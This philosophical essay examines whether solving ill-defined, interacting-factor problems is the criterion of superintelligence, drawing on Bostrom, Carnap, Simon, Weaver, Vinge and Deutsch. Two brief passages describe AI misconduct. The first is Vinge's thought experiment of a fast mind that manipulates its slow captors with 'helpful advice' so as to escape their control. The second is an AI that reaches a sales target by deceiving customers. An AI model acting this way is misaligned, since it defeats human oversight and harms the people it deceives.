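# Is solving multi-factor problems, rather than speed or memory, the criterion of superintelligence?

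## The claim and what a criterion has to do

Superintelligence usually means an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance. Most people who use the word have machines in mind, though it could equally describe an enhanced human or a very well-organised group. There is no agreed way to tell when a mind has reached that level.

The mathematician I. J. Good gave an early definition in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), where he imagined a machine that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom applied the word to any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of ...". Both definitions require outperforming humans in nearly every domain, but neither specifies how. *AI as IA* (2025) describes Bostrom's wording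 as noncommittal about implementation.

A different proposal is that a mind is superintelligent if, and only if, it can solve ill-defined problems with many interacting factors far better than people can. Fast thinking and a large memory do not count. A factor is any variable that affects the outcome, and two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. A problem is ill-defined when nobody has fully fixed the goal, the permitted moves or the test of success in advance.

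The claim is appealing because a calculator is fast and a database stores a lot, yet neither can plan a city's response to an epidemic. Closing the schools slows the infection, but how much depends on how many children have already had it and whether they still meet elsewhere. Closing them sends parents home, some of whom are nurses. The outcome also depends on hospital beds, tests, wages and public patience, and the planner has no formula for weighing a month of schooling against a number of deaths.

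Many writers share the intuition about calculators. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) denies that an abacus, a slide rule or a computer is more intelligent than a human merely because it computes faster and more accurately. Good made a similar point about memory. He wrote that a chess program could sometimes beat a grandmaster with a stored opening trap, but that this would be "a hollow victory". He suggested shuffling the pieces on the back rank before each game so that learning the openings by rote would be no use. But Good did not go as far as the proposal does. Although he thought the greatest mental achievements depend on more than memory, he also thought a machine with human methods of recall would be a big step towards ultraintelligence.

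The proposal is informal, and no published author seems to have stated it in these words. The closest wording is in *Superintelligence*, an unsigned glossary entry from Envisioning, which says superintelligence is "not merely about processing speed or memory capacity". But the entry emphasizes depth and breadth of reasoning, which is vaguer than solving multi-factor problems. Two other ideas are closer in substance. The first is the view of intelligence as complex problem solving, which *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) examines as a candidate for comparing humans with machines. The second is Bostrom's "quality superintelligence", which *Quality superintelligence*, an Effective Altruism Forum entry by Pablo and Leo, defines as a system at least as fast as a typical human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent. The proposal also resembles an older definition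 by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, quoted in Pei Wang's *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, that intelligence usually means "the ability to solve hard problems". The proposal adds an account of what makes a problem hard.

### Three readings of the claim

That account runs three demands together, and they come apart in ordinary cases.

Handling many factors is not enough to make a system superintelligent. A large company's payroll software processes tens of thousands of figures, and nobody considers it highly intelligent. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) quotes a 2005 passage in which the inventor Ray Kurzweil already credited "narrow AI", meaning software for one specific job, with the ability to consider "thousands of variables simultaneously". If that ability were sufficient, superintelligence would have existed by 2005.

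The criterion could instead require that the factors interact. This would exclude payroll, which is mostly addition, but still include chess. A knight's value depends on where the other pieces stand, so a player can't value each piece separately and add up the results. Yet the rules of chess fix every legal move and define winning exactly. *AI as IA* counts Deep Blue, the computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, as a domain-specific or narrow superintelligence. If interaction is the whole test, it is hard to explain why Deep Blue's superintelligence is only narrow.

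The criterion could instead require that the problem be ill-defined. That would exclude chess but include some problems with few factors. For example, whether to tell a dying friend a painful truth may depend on only two or three considerations, with no rule for weighing them and no agreed way to tell afterwards whether one chose well.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* gives this last reading some theoretical backing. In decision theory the "state space" is the list of ways the world might be, and the paper treats general reasoning ability as the ability to draw up a realistic list. The list matters because a sensible planner discards any action that is dominated, meaning that another action does at least as well in every listed state and better in at least one. An epidemic planner whose list omits the possibility that people without symptoms spread the disease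 will wrongly reject testing them, because the tests cost money and gain nothing in any listed state. If the list includes states that aren't real possibilities, the planner can keep options that should have been discarded. Once the list is drawn up, a calculator can do much of the remaining arithmetic.

A defender of the proposal will probably want a problem to make all three demands at once, as the epidemic does. That is reasonable, but most of the evidence concerns one demand at a time. A study of how many variables people can handle at once provides little evidence about what they do when the goal is unclear.

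### Conditions, degrees and thresholds

A criterion is a test that sorts cases into those that fall under a concept and those that do not. Wang puts the job of a definition in the standard way: it draws the concept's boundary by giving necessary and sufficient conditions. Having four sides is necessary for being a square, since nothing without four sides is one, but it isn't sufficient, since other rectangles have four sides too. Being a spaniel is sufficient for being a dog and not necessary. Write S for "is superintelligent" and M for "has the multi-factor ability". Then:

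- M is necessary for S if everything that is S is also M (S → M). One superintelligent mind without the ability would refute this.
- M is sufficient for S if everything that is M is also S (M → S). One mind with the ability that was plainly not superintelligent would refute this.
- M is a criterion in the full sense only if both hold (S ↔ M).

The calculator example shows only that speed is not sufficient for superintelligence. It does not show that speed is unnecessary, or that more speed would add nothing to a mind that already had everything else it needed. An engine cannot go anywhere by itself, but it still matters to a car. The database example likewise shows only that memory is not sufficient.

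If superintelligence requires the ability to solve multi-factor problems, and that ability requires a good memory, then superintelligence requires a good memory. So it is safe to say that "memory does not count" if this means that a good memory is not enough for superintelligence, but whether superintelligence is possible without one depends on the factual question of whether solving multi-factor problems requires it.

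"Superintelligent", like "feverish", describes the top of a scale. Fever is a body temperature above a threshold, which doctors commonly put at about 38 °C. Someone could be right to measure temperature and still choose a bad threshold. For Wang, intelligence is also a matter of degree, and a definition should give some guidance on how to determine the degree. The proposal specifies which scale to use but describes the threshold only as "far better than people can".

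*From AGI to ASI* (2026) raises the question of which people superintelligence in general should be compared with, but sets it aside as beyond its scope. A bolder definition, collected in *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), puts superintelligence at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. This only means something if the two distances can be compared. In *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, Wang (2022) warns that being able to compare minds does not entail being able to measure them. There may be no natural unit, and some pairs of minds may have no order at all. For example, a chess prodigy who cannot run a household and a good mayor who cannot play chess perhaps cannot be ranked against each other.

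One way to avoid the difficulty is to ask whether a system solves multi-factor problems that no human can solve, instead of measuring distances. This test needs no unit, but someone must be able to recognise the solutions.

### Carnap's four requirements

Even a perfectly precise test can test for the wrong thing. In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), the philosopher Rudolf Carnap considered how to judge a definition meant to replace a vague everyday concept with an exact one, a replacement he called "explication". He thought we should ask whether an explication is satisfactory, and more satisfactory than its rivals, rather than whether it is strictly right or wrong. He gave four requirements.

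The first is similarity to ordinary use. The new concept should apply in most of the cases where people used the old one, though considerable differences are allowed. Carnap's example is the word "fish", which once included whales and seals. Zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept that excludes them but still covers most of the animals people had called fish. Chen gives the example of defining intelligence as the time a person takes to run 100 metres, which is exact but fails this requirement because it has nothing to do with what people mean by intelligence.

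The second requirement is exactness, which means that the rules for using the concept should be clear enough to connect it with other scientific concepts. Chen faults a dictionary definition of intelligence as the ability to "understand and learn well", because "understand" is about as obscure as "intelligence" and "well" means different things to different people.

The third requirement, fruitfulness, is that the concept should help in stating general laws. Temperature is the model case because it appears in so many of them. Carnap also had in mind quantities that psychologists had defined precisely, by describing a test exactly, but then dropped when they found no laws connecting the scores with anything else.

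Simplicity matters least, and only when concepts do about equally well on the other three requirements. For example, a single measurement would be better than a weighted average of a dozen subtests if it predicted just as much.

How strictly to apply the four requirements is disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* treats them as desiderata, not as an exhaustive list or as necessary and sufficient conditions. Chen is stricter and rejects any definition that does badly on even one. Wang expects a compromise, with researchers weighting the requirements differently. The looser view seems closer to Carnap, who openly traded the requirements off against one another.

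Chen has already assessed the definition closest to this claim, intelligence as complex problem solving, against the four requirements. It does very well on simplicity, and its similarity to ordinary use is fair, provided the problems cover a wide range. Its worst fault is inexactness. The definition needs the word "complex" because some slime moulds can find the shortest path through a maze, and nobody considers them more intelligent than people on that basis. But there is no accepted scale of complexity, and the same problem may be hard for one solver and easy for another. The definition is also less fruitful for comparing the most capable machines, because once they solve every problem whose answer humans know, distinguishing between them requires problems whose answers humans do not know.

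Counting factors, or interactions, would make the criterion exact, at least once everyone accepts the same list of factors. But a count departs from ordinary use, because payroll software would score well. Handling ill-defined problems is much closer to what people admire in a good planner, but it is hard to see how anyone would count ill-definedness. So the more exact versions of the claim tend to be less similar to ordinary use. We can't tell from the definitions alone whether some combination would be both tolerably exact and tolerably close to ordinary use.

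### Four questions for the claim

Is the ability necessary for superintelligence? Claims that superintelligence requires some such ability are common. *Situation Perception* (Yuan and Chua, 2026) argues that it depends on a capacity to build, revise and act within internal simulations of possible worlds, which sounds like much of what the epidemic planner does. The paper lists long-term compressed memory among the three core components of this capacity, so on its account memory is part of the ability that was supposed to replace it. The ability is not necessary if a mind could be superintelligent by far outdoing people at, say, mathematics and physics while being no better than a competent official at running a city.

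The criterion is sufficient only if every system that meets it is superintelligent. A system that plans better than any government but can do little else would meet it, yet Good's and Bostrom's definitions would both exclude that system because it lacks breadth. A defender of the claim could reply that no such system is possible, because planning for a city draws on nearly everything a mind can do. That reply assumes that abilities depend on one another in this way, which could be wrong.

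The ability to solve multi-factor problems is difficult to measure. No city goes through the same epidemic twice, for example, so a good plan is hard to tell from a lucky one. *SuperARC* (Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that needs no human answer key because it is based on compression, prediction and problem complexity. This makes the test more exact, but it remains to be shown that a high score on it goes with good judgement about schools and hospital beds.

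The ability to solve multi-factor problems may be hard to separate from speed and memory. A plan for an epidemic is useless if it is ready only after the epidemic has ended, and a planner who remembers no earlier epidemic starts at a disadvantage. The clearest test would be to vary the ability while holding speed and memory fixed, or to raise only speed and memory and see whether performance on multi-factor problems improves. If it does, anyone defending the criterion would have to explain why speed and memory are not part of it.

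## What makes a problem multi-factor or ill-defined

A problem with a million factors can be easier than one with fifteen. In *Science and Complexity* (1948), the mathematician Warren Weaver illustrated this with billiard balls. Nineteenth-century mechanics can predict the path of one ball and, with a surprising amount of extra work, the paths of two or three. The same laws of motion apply to ten or fifteen balls, but following every collision is too much work to be practical. With millions of balls on a very large table, the problem gets easier again, because statistics can give the average number of balls that hit a stretch of rail each second, even though nobody can trace a particular ball. A life insurance company uses the same kind of average to estimate roughly how many people will die next year without knowing which ones.

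The averages work only because the billiard balls move haphazardly. If all the balls were lined up along one rail and sent straight across the table, they would never hit each other and the averages would fail. Weaver therefore separated "disorganized complexity", where many variables behave erratically and averages are enough, from "organized complexity", where a sizeable number of factors depend on one another in a definite way. His examples of the second kind include ageing, the price of wheat and how to stabilise a currency. He thought the organisation of these problems mattered more than the number of variables.

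That counts against a criterion based only on the number of factors. But the billiard table example also counts against the idea that speed doesn't matter. In 1948, working out the motion of fifteen balls took too much labour to be practical, while a computer game now calculates their collisions as the player watches. The only thing that changed is the number of steps a machine can complete in a second. Weaver hoped the new electronic computers would help with problems of organized complexity, partly because of their speed and "memories". He also placed hope in mixed teams of specialists, like the wartime groups that worked on anti-submarine tactics, whose outstanding British members included an endocrinologist and an X-ray crystallographer.

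### How interactions multiply

Suppose an epidemic planner has ten measures, each of which is either on or off. If the measures don't interact, the planner needs only eleven numbers: the infections expected with no measures, and the effect of each measure. The planner can then estimate infections under any plan by adding the effects of the measures that are on to the number expected with none.

Suppose closing schools prevents 300 infections a week and free testing prevents 200, but the two together prevent only 400 rather than 500, because testing would have caught some of the cases that closing schools prevented. This shortfall of 100 is an interaction between two factors. If its size depends on whether sick workers get paid to stay at home, there is also an interaction among all three factors.

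Each of n factors can pair with n − 1 others. Multiplying n by n − 1 counts every pair twice, so there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Larger groups of factors might also interact. Each factor is either in a group or out of it, which gives 2ⁿ groups. Removing the empty group and the n groups with a single member leaves 2ⁿ − n − 1 possible interactions. For four factors, this is six pairs, four triples and one group of four, or 11 in total.

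| Factors | Pairs | Possible interactions of two or more factors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 11 |
| 10 | 45 | 1,013 |
| 20 | 190 | 1,048,555 |
| 30 | 435 | 1,073,741,793 |

Adding an eleventh measure to a set of ten adds one individual effect and 1,023 possible interactions. This is why payroll software can easily process many independent entries, while a planner with ten interacting measures may be unable to work out their combined effect.

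The psychologists Dörner and Funke (2017), in *Complex Problem Solving*, suggest telling the two situations apart by asking whether it helps to vary one thing at a time and watch what happens. With ten measures, that strategy takes eleven trials and finds every separate effect, but it never shows what two changes do together. They also report a 1985 experiment in which Funke varied the number of causal links in a simulated system, and people's solutions got worse as the links increased.

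The number of interactions in a problem depends on how one measures the outcome, which is one obstacle to using that number as a measure of difficulty. Suppose there are 1,000 infections a week, and masks and school closures each halve whatever number they start from. Either one alone prevents 500 infections. Together they leave 250, so adding the second prevents only 250 more, and the two interact. But if the planner records the same epidemic in percentages, each cuts infections by half whether or not the other is in force, and there is no interaction.

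The other obstacle is that a problem with very few factors can still be hard. Dörner and Funke note that some small systems behave in very complex and unstable ways. For example, suppose we take a number between 0 and 1, multiply it by one minus itself, then by four, and repeat. Starting from 0.2000, the thirteenth result is about 0.0002. Starting from 0.2001, it is about 0.74. The error roughly doubles at each step, on average, so even a forecaster who knows the exact rule can't predict far ahead. Measuring the starting value ten times more precisely extends the forecast by only three or four steps. A superintelligent forecaster with the same measurements would do little better than a careful student, so this hard problem is a poor test of intelligence.

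### Why real problems are often easier

Many of the 1,013 possible interactions among ten factors could be zero or too small to matter. Engineers who test industrial processes commonly start by assuming that interactions among three or more factors are negligible, though some processes violate this assumption. If there are no interactions at all, a dozen well-chosen trials, out of 1,024 possible combinations, are enough to estimate the separate effect of each factor.

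A problem may also split into parts. If ten factors fall into two groups of five, and no factor interacts with anything outside its own group, each group has at most 26 interactions, so the planner has to consider at most 52 instead of 1,013. With twenty factors in four such groups, the maximum falls from over a million to 104.

There is some reason to expect such groups. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon described a complex system as one with many parts that interact in a non-simple way. He argued that such systems are frequently hierarchies of parts within parts, as when cells make up tissues and tissues make up organs. Mie Augier and Simon, in a passage reproduced in Athenarium's *Stacking dolls, hierarchies, and complex systems*, call a system "nearly decomposable" when interaction is much denser and faster within its components than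 between them. *Complex systems* (2011), a blog post on Simon's ideas, explains that the behaviour of a fully decomposable system is just the sum of what its parts do independently.

Simon illustrated the advantage of such a structure with two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches each have about 1,000 parts. Tempus builds a watch in one go, and if the telephone rings the unfinished watch falls to pieces. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of an interruption each time either man adds a part. Then:

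- Tempus completes a watch in only about 44 of every million attempts, because he needs 1,000 uninterrupted steps in a row (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰). Hora completes a ten-part unit about nine times in ten (0.99¹⁰).
- An interruption costs Tempus about 100 parts' worth of work on average, and costs Hora about five.
- Hora has to complete 111 units for each watch, which is his one disadvantage.

Simon estimated that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long as Hora to assemble a watch. He used the parable to explain how complicated organisms could evolve in the time available, but it also applies to planning. A planner who can settle the hospital rota separately doesn't have to reopen it whenever something changes in the schools.

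How far society splits up like this is disputed. *Complex systems* objects that labour unions and business lobbies influence the state without being contained in it, and that a lobby may affect both a government department and a healthcare company. *Simon on complexity* (2013) goes further, calling Simon's view of social complexity significantly incomplete because he kept to hierarchies and nearly decomposable systems even after other researchers had moved on to different models. In the epidemic, schools and hospitals look like separate departments with separate budgets, but closing the schools sends some nurses home. A planner who splits the problem along departmental lines will miss this link.

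Finding a good split is therefore part of the skill, so it is odd to score a solver by the number of interactions it handles. Someone who sees that nearly all of the 1,013 interactions can be ignored, but that the one involving the nurses can't, handles very few and probably understands the problem better than someone who tries to estimate them all.

### Goals and tests that nobody has fixed

Dörner and Funke contrast a well-defined problem with an ill-defined one. The first is a false equation made of matchsticks, IV = III + III, which the solver has to correct by moving one stick. The goal and the permitted moves are clear, and anyone can check that VI = III + III is right. The second is the conflict between Israel and Palestine. It isn't clear what would count as a solution, and even if both sides agreed on two states, many issues would remain.

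Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, tried to say what separates such cases. He thought a formal definition was impossible, so he collected six marks that writers had proposed for a well-defined problem:

1. There is a definite test for any proposed solution, and a mechanical way to apply it.
2. The solver can represent the starting point, the goal and every state it might pass through on the way.
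3. It can represent the moves, including illegal ones that it might want to think about.
4. It can represent anything it might learn about the problem.
5. If the solution involves acting on the world, the solver's picture of how the world responds is completely accurate.
6. All of this takes only a practicable amount of computation and search.

Designing a house has none of these, at least if the architect is trying to be original. There is no test for the best house. The possible materials range from marble to ice and camel hides, and nobody could list them all beforehand. Models and drawings predict the finished building only roughly, and Simon mentions that Frank Lloyd Wright's roofs often leaked.

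According to Simon, architects still manage to finish houses because they work on small, well-defined pieces. For instance, the heating system must keep the house at 70 °F when it is −5 °F outside, and an engineer can calculate whether it will. As the work proceeds, the architect remembers or looks up new requirements and options, and each changes the problem. Simon found the same pattern in an account of how the British navy designed a battleship. About fourteen departments each started with a fairly clear task, then discovered that their requirements overlapped. They had to compromise around a table, and the project as a whole still had none of the six marks of a well-defined problem.

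The design theorist Horst Rittel and the planner Melvin Webber called the problems of public policy "wicked" in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973), contrasting them with the "tame" problems of chess players and engineers. They listed ten ways in which the two differ. A wicked problem has no definitive formulation, because describing it already commits the planner to one kind of remedy. For example, a planner who attributes street crime to a shortage of police will propose hiring more, while one who attributes it to a shortage of jobs will propose something else. The work has no clear end, so planners stop when they run out of time or money. Solutions are better or worse rather than true or false, and people with different interests will judge them differently. There is also little room for trial and error, because a city can't easily remove a motorway it has built as a test.

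Much of the difficulty Simon describes is ignorance, which the architect reduces by remembering or looking things up, but some of what Rittel and Webber describe is disagreement. A planner might know exactly how many deaths a month of school closure would prevent, and citizens could still disagree about whether the closure was worth it. More knowledge would not settle that disagreement. It is also hard to say what it would mean for a mind to be far better than people at settling it, unless everyone first agreed on whose judgement counts.

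### The psychologists' list

Psychologists who study complex problem solving, the control of systems with many linked and partly hidden variables, bring these strands together. They usually describe a complex problem by five features, and *Complex problem solving* (2015) calls the list uncontroversial in the field:

- There are relatively many variables.
- The variables are linked, so a single intervention has several consequences, including side effects.
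- The situation changes over time, sometimes without the solver doing anything.
- Some of the variables, or the links between them, are hidden.
- There are several goals, and they often conflict.

The first two are the many factors and the interactions required by the proposal. Conflicting goals are one reason a problem can be ill-defined. Hidden information and change over time are missing from the proposal, and a defender might well want to add them. Dörner and Funke quote the passage in *War and Peace* where Prince Andrei explains to Pierre why war isn't like chess. A chess player can see all the opponent's possible moves, but a commander in war may not even know where the enemy is, and a battalion is sometimes stronger than a division, depending on circumstances that nobody can know.

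The list does not specify how much of each feature is enough. Early researchers built simulations with about 20 variables, then 60, and eventually about 2,000. Others later looked for the smallest system that would still count as complex, but Dörner and Funke reported in 2017 that nobody had clearly identified the point where simple systems become complex. *Missing the Wood for the Wrong Trees* (2017) argues that the field's central term is still vague, which makes findings hard to combine. The paper recommends separating the task from the person doing it and from the situation in which they do it, and notes that researchers can describe a task by its own attributes, such as the materials it presents. If this works, complexity would have a meaning independent of the solver.

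### Structure depends on the solver

Simon gave a reason to doubt that it fully works. The six marks mostly describe a relation between the problem and its solver. What counts as a "practicable amount of computation," for example, depends on the solver's power and patience.

Chess is the clearest example of a problem that is well-defined or ill-defined depending on the solver's power. The best move is well-defined for a mind with unlimited computing power. A real player or program can't follow every line to the end of the game, so it has to estimate roughly how good a position is and revise its view when the opponent does something unexpected. Simon concluded that chess is well-defined while one is considering a single move and ill-defined over a whole game. A criterion that demands ill-defined problems therefore excludes chess if one judges the game by its rules alone, but includes it if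 one judges by the problem that a player with limited computing power faces, and Deep Blue beat Kasparov at that problem.

Simon also suggested that ill-defined problems may differ from well-defined ones only in the size of the knowledge base. The solver can attend to only a little information at a time, but almost anything in a large long-term memory might turn out to matter, so the problem keeps changing as the solver retrieves more. Dörner and Funke hold instead that the two kinds of problem require different mental processes, though they acknowledge dissent on this point. If Simon is even roughly right, handling ill-defined problems depends largely on retrieving the right information from a large memory at the right moment, so it would be strange to make that ability the criterion of superintelligence while excluding memory.

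Whether a problem is ill-defined depends partly on the solver, which creates a further difficulty for any criterion meant to rank solvers. Suppose a mind gets credit for solving problems that are ill-defined for that mind. A beginner who muddles through the design of a garden shed then gets credit, but an expert who has built hundreds of sheds gets none, because the job is routine for the expert. As a mind improves, fewer problems remain ill-defined for it, so the most capable minds would have the fewest opportunities to earn credit. A mind with unlimited knowledge and computing power might find problems ill-defined only when people disagree about the goal.

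*It Requires More Than Intelligence to Solve Consequential World Problems* (2021) distinguishes complicated problems, which have known solutions and experts who can supply them, from complex problems, which are new and have neither. By this definition, a complex problem becomes a complicated one once somebody has solved it and taught others how.

### Using people as the yardstick

Chen objects to defining intelligence as complex problem solving mainly because this dependence on the solver makes the definition inexact. Laboratory tasks taken from ordinary life, such as earning a certain revenue in a simulated shop, may also be harder for some people than for others, and machines differ even more than people because their hardware varies more. Chen also imagines a person inside a robot with superhuman strength and precision, who will solve more problems than the same person outside it without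 being more intelligent. The epidemic example has the same difficulty, since a planner with twice as many hospital beds will probably get better results.

Chen also worries about testing. It is unclear whether an AI system that reaches its sales target by deceiving customers, with no grasp of the ethics, should count as solving the problem intelligently. Harder problems are also less likely to have a single correct answer. The most capable systems need to be tested on problems that no human has solved, and this is most difficult when those problems are ill-defined. A mechanical proof checker can confirm a proof that no human could have found, so we can recognise superhuman ability at proving theorems. But this works because theorem proving has a definite test, the first of Simon's marks. The more a criterion relies on problems without such a test, the harder it is to tell whether a machine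 has solved them.

A defender could reply that difficulty need not vary with the solver if it is defined relative to people. Employment analysts already do something like this. *Inequality, Education, Workforce Preparedness, and Complex Problem Solving* (2018) describes a scale in O*NET, an American database of occupations, on which analysts rate how much complex problem solving a job requires. The scale runs from laying out tools to complete a job, through redesigning a floor layout to take advantage of new manufacturing techniques, to planning and carrying out emergency relief for a major metropolitan area, a problem similar to the epidemic.

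This reply is stronger for superintelligence than for intelligence in general. Superintelligence already means greatly exceeding human performance, so defining it requires some comparison with people. That comparison does conflict with Chen's aim of a definition that treats humans and machines alike, because it makes humans the standard.

A difficulty scale based only on human failure would rate some problems as very hard for reasons that have nothing to do with interacting factors. Almost nobody can multiply two twenty-digit numbers in their head, for example, but a very simple computer program can multiply them. The scale also can't show which of two problems is harder if every person fails both, and those are the problems on which we would want to compare superintelligent systems. Finally, equal steps on the scale may not be equal achievements for a machine. Chen makes this point about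 IQ scores, which give a person's position relative to other people. A rise from 50 to 55 might be a large improvement for an AI system even though it looks small on the human scale.

A partial remedy for tasks like the twenty-digit multiplication is to give people a month, a library, a calculator and as much paper as they like. If they now succeed, as they would with the multiplication, the task was hard only because they lacked time, stored information or somewhere to write things down. If they still fail, the task is hard for some other reason and belongs in a test of the proposal. Sorting tasks this way would be easy for puzzles and simulated shops, but much harder for an actual epidemic, which would change during the month the planner spent on it.

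## Theoretical arguments on whether speed and memory are enough

Giving people a month, a library and a calculator raises their speed and memory a little. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued about the extreme case, in which a mind gains vastly more speed and memory but is otherwise unchanged. If that would make the mind superintelligent, the proposed criterion is wrong to exclude speed and memory.

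### The fast dog and the three forms

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) asked whether a dog's mind, speeded up enormously, would gain any human insight from a thousand years of "doggy living". Those thousand years would take about nine hours at a million times normal speed, and Vinge clearly expected the dog to gain no human insight from them.

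Vernor Vinge called a human-like mind that merely runs fast "weak superhumanity". He thought "strong superhumanity" would involve more than a faster clock, though he admitted that it was hard to say precisely what it would be.

The weak kind, whose only advantage is speed, would still be formidable. Vinge imagined a prisoner locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly, so that each of the prisoner's years lasts about half a minute for them. He had little doubt that the prisoner, over some years, could come up with "helpful advice" that incidentally led to freedom. To get out, the prisoner has to take account of what the masters want, what they suspect and what they will check, with no list of permitted moves. This is an ill-defined, multi-factor problem, and in Vinge's thought experiment speed alone is enough to solve it.

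Vinge's example of a dog mind run at high speed shows at most that speed isn't enough for a dog's mind. Nobody has run the experiment, but few people would expect the dog to reach human insight. The example is much weaker evidence about a fast human mind. Vinge also added that the result might be different if the dog mind were "cleverly rewired" before being sped up.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* has a similar division, with three forms instead of two:

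- A speed superintelligence "can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster", in the words of the EA Forum's *Speed superintelligence*.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects. According to the EA Forum entry on the term, their overall performance across many very general domains vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system.
- A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, even if it is no better or faster at the work they can do.

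*Superintelligence 5*, a summary of Bostrom's chapter for an online reading group, compares these with three ways of being a better baker: baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better cakes.

The proposal is roughly that only quality counts. But Pablo and Leo's definition includes a minimum speed, so a mind that produced wonderful plans for handling epidemics at the rate of one a century would not qualify. Speed alone is also not enough for the first form, speed superintelligence, which must be able to do everything a human mind can do.

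The collective form fits the proposal worst. *Superintelligence 5* describes it as especially good at tasks that split into parts many minds can work on at once, but problems whose factors interact heavily don't split well. Ten people looking for a fact on the internet will find it only a bit sooner than one person, while one person working ten times as fast will find it in a tenth of the time. The summary suggests that a comparable speed intelligence could do anything a collective can, at least as well.

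One commenter there doubts that adding people to a collective improves its quality much. Europe had fewer than 200 million people in 1700 and still produced Newton, yet today's far larger population of scientists doesn't seem to contain proportionally more Newtons. Another commenter, who works on graphene, offers a different explanation from that field, where the early experiments were simple and won a Nobel Prize, and each later one has been harder. Both explanations fit the facts, so the comparison with 1700 can't show how much quality a larger collective would have.

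Bostrom (1997), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, did not count companies or the scientific community as superintelligent, arguing that they are not intellects and do worse than a single brain in many fields. He gave the example that nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community, which is a limitation of speed.

### Deutsch's case that people are already universal

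The physicist David Deutsch thinks there is no quality superintelligence to be had. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he was answering the astronomer Martin Rees, who had suggested that some aspects of reality may be beyond human brains in the way that quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, a forum post, reproduces the passage. Deutsch gave a fuller version to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *David Deutsch*. Put together, the argument runs:

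1. A human brain is a universal computer, meaning that it can run any program if it has enough time and memory.
2. So the only hardware limits on what a brain can compute are its speed and its memory.
3. People can add to both. They have used pencil and paper for centuries, they now use computers, and if somebody builds a machine that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking.
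4. So no other mind has hardware that puts its ideas permanently out of reach of a suitably equipped person.
5. What remains is the idea that some things are explicable only to superhumans, whatever equipment people have. Deutsch regards this as a claim that the world isn't explicable, and compares it to believing in Persephone.

The first step rests on Alan Turing's 1936 description of an abstract computing machine, which he modelled on a person calculating with pencil and paper. The person looks at a symbol, follows a rule, writes another symbol and moves along the page. Everything a digital computer does is a long series of steps like these, so a patient person with enough paper can carry out any computation. If a superintelligent mind is a program, the person can run it too.

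Deutsch argues that even if some kinds of thought, such as mathematical insight, needed a special part of the brain, a device could do that part's job. The part would affect the rest of the brain only through electrical signals and chemicals, so a device that computed which signals to send would work just as well. A person born without the part could therefore have it added.

If all this is right, the proposal has a problem, because speed and memory, which it says don't count, would be the only hardware differences between a superintelligence and us. But Deutsch also thinks minds differ in their software, by which he means the knowledge and ideas they have acquired. He guesses that an ape's brain could run a human mind if someone rearranged it neuron by neuron. On that view a dog, too, might need a different program more than a bigger brain, and Vinge's remark about rewiring suggests the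 same. They disagree about whether there could be a program as far beyond ours as ours is beyond a dog's. Vinge thought there could, but Deutsch thinks there is only one such jump, to being able to explain things in general, and that people have already made it.

Patel challenged Deutsch with a survey that puts about 21 to 24 per cent of Americans at the lowest level of literacy, unable to do things such as add up a bank deposit slip, and asked whether they could work out the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch said they could in principle. He compared them to a friend who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want to enough to learn it. Patel replied that identical twins raised in different families have IQ scores that correlate at about 0.8, and that this looks like an effect of hardware. Deutsch suggested that some unnoticed trait the twins share might lead both sets of parents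 to treat them alike. He couldn't say what the trait was, and Patel's explanation seems simpler.

But even if Deutsch is right about the twins, his universality concerns what people could eventually understand. Two people may have the same range in this sense and still differ enormously in what they can do within a week. The proposed criterion, like most discussion of superintelligence, concerns what a mind can actually do, and recognizing this difference resolves a fair amount of the dispute.

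### Carrying out a procedure and finding one

Bostrom's 1997 paper gives two estimates of the brain's computing power, 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations a second. At the lower estimate, a person with paper who performs one operation a second would need about three million years to work through one second of a human brain's activity.

In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essayist Gwern writes that an ant with galaxies of notebooks and billions of years could perhaps understand human civilisation, but no such ant will ever exist. If it did, the understanding would be more in the notebooks than in the ant, and it's unclear who would have set the ant up to use them well.

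Commenters on the forum post about Deutsch raised related objections. One imagined someone with an infinite notebook and infinite time computing a value of the Ackermann function too large for anyone to write out in practice. The result would mean nothing to the person who computed it. Another thought that as a small child he could have learned to shuffle the symbols of Boolean logic without knowing why, but couldn't have worked out a rule again if he had forgotten it. A third defended Deutsch, saying he never equated the ability to compute everything with the ability to explain everything. That is correct, and Deutsch treats the software as a separate half of the argument, but it means that the point about pencil and paper can't establish the conclusion by itself.

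The clerk also needs instructions. Suppose the clerk follows a strong chess program by hand and, after some centuries, beats a grandmaster. Whoever wrote the program worked out how to play chess well, while the clerk only followed it. A defender of the proposal can say that superintelligence is the ability to find such procedures, not the ability to carry them out faster.

This reply is good, but finding a procedure is partly a matter of speed too. In principle, the clerk could find the chess program by brute force, trying every possible program against the grandmaster in order of length. Some programs never finish, so the clerk would have to run them in turns, a few steps at a time. Each extra binary digit doubles the number of programs to try. A program of 1,000 binary digits is tiny, about as long as two lines of text, but there are roughly 10³⁰¹ programs of that length, and no machine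 will ever get through them. Finding a procedure therefore reduces to carrying one out only if speed is unlimited, which is impossible in practice.
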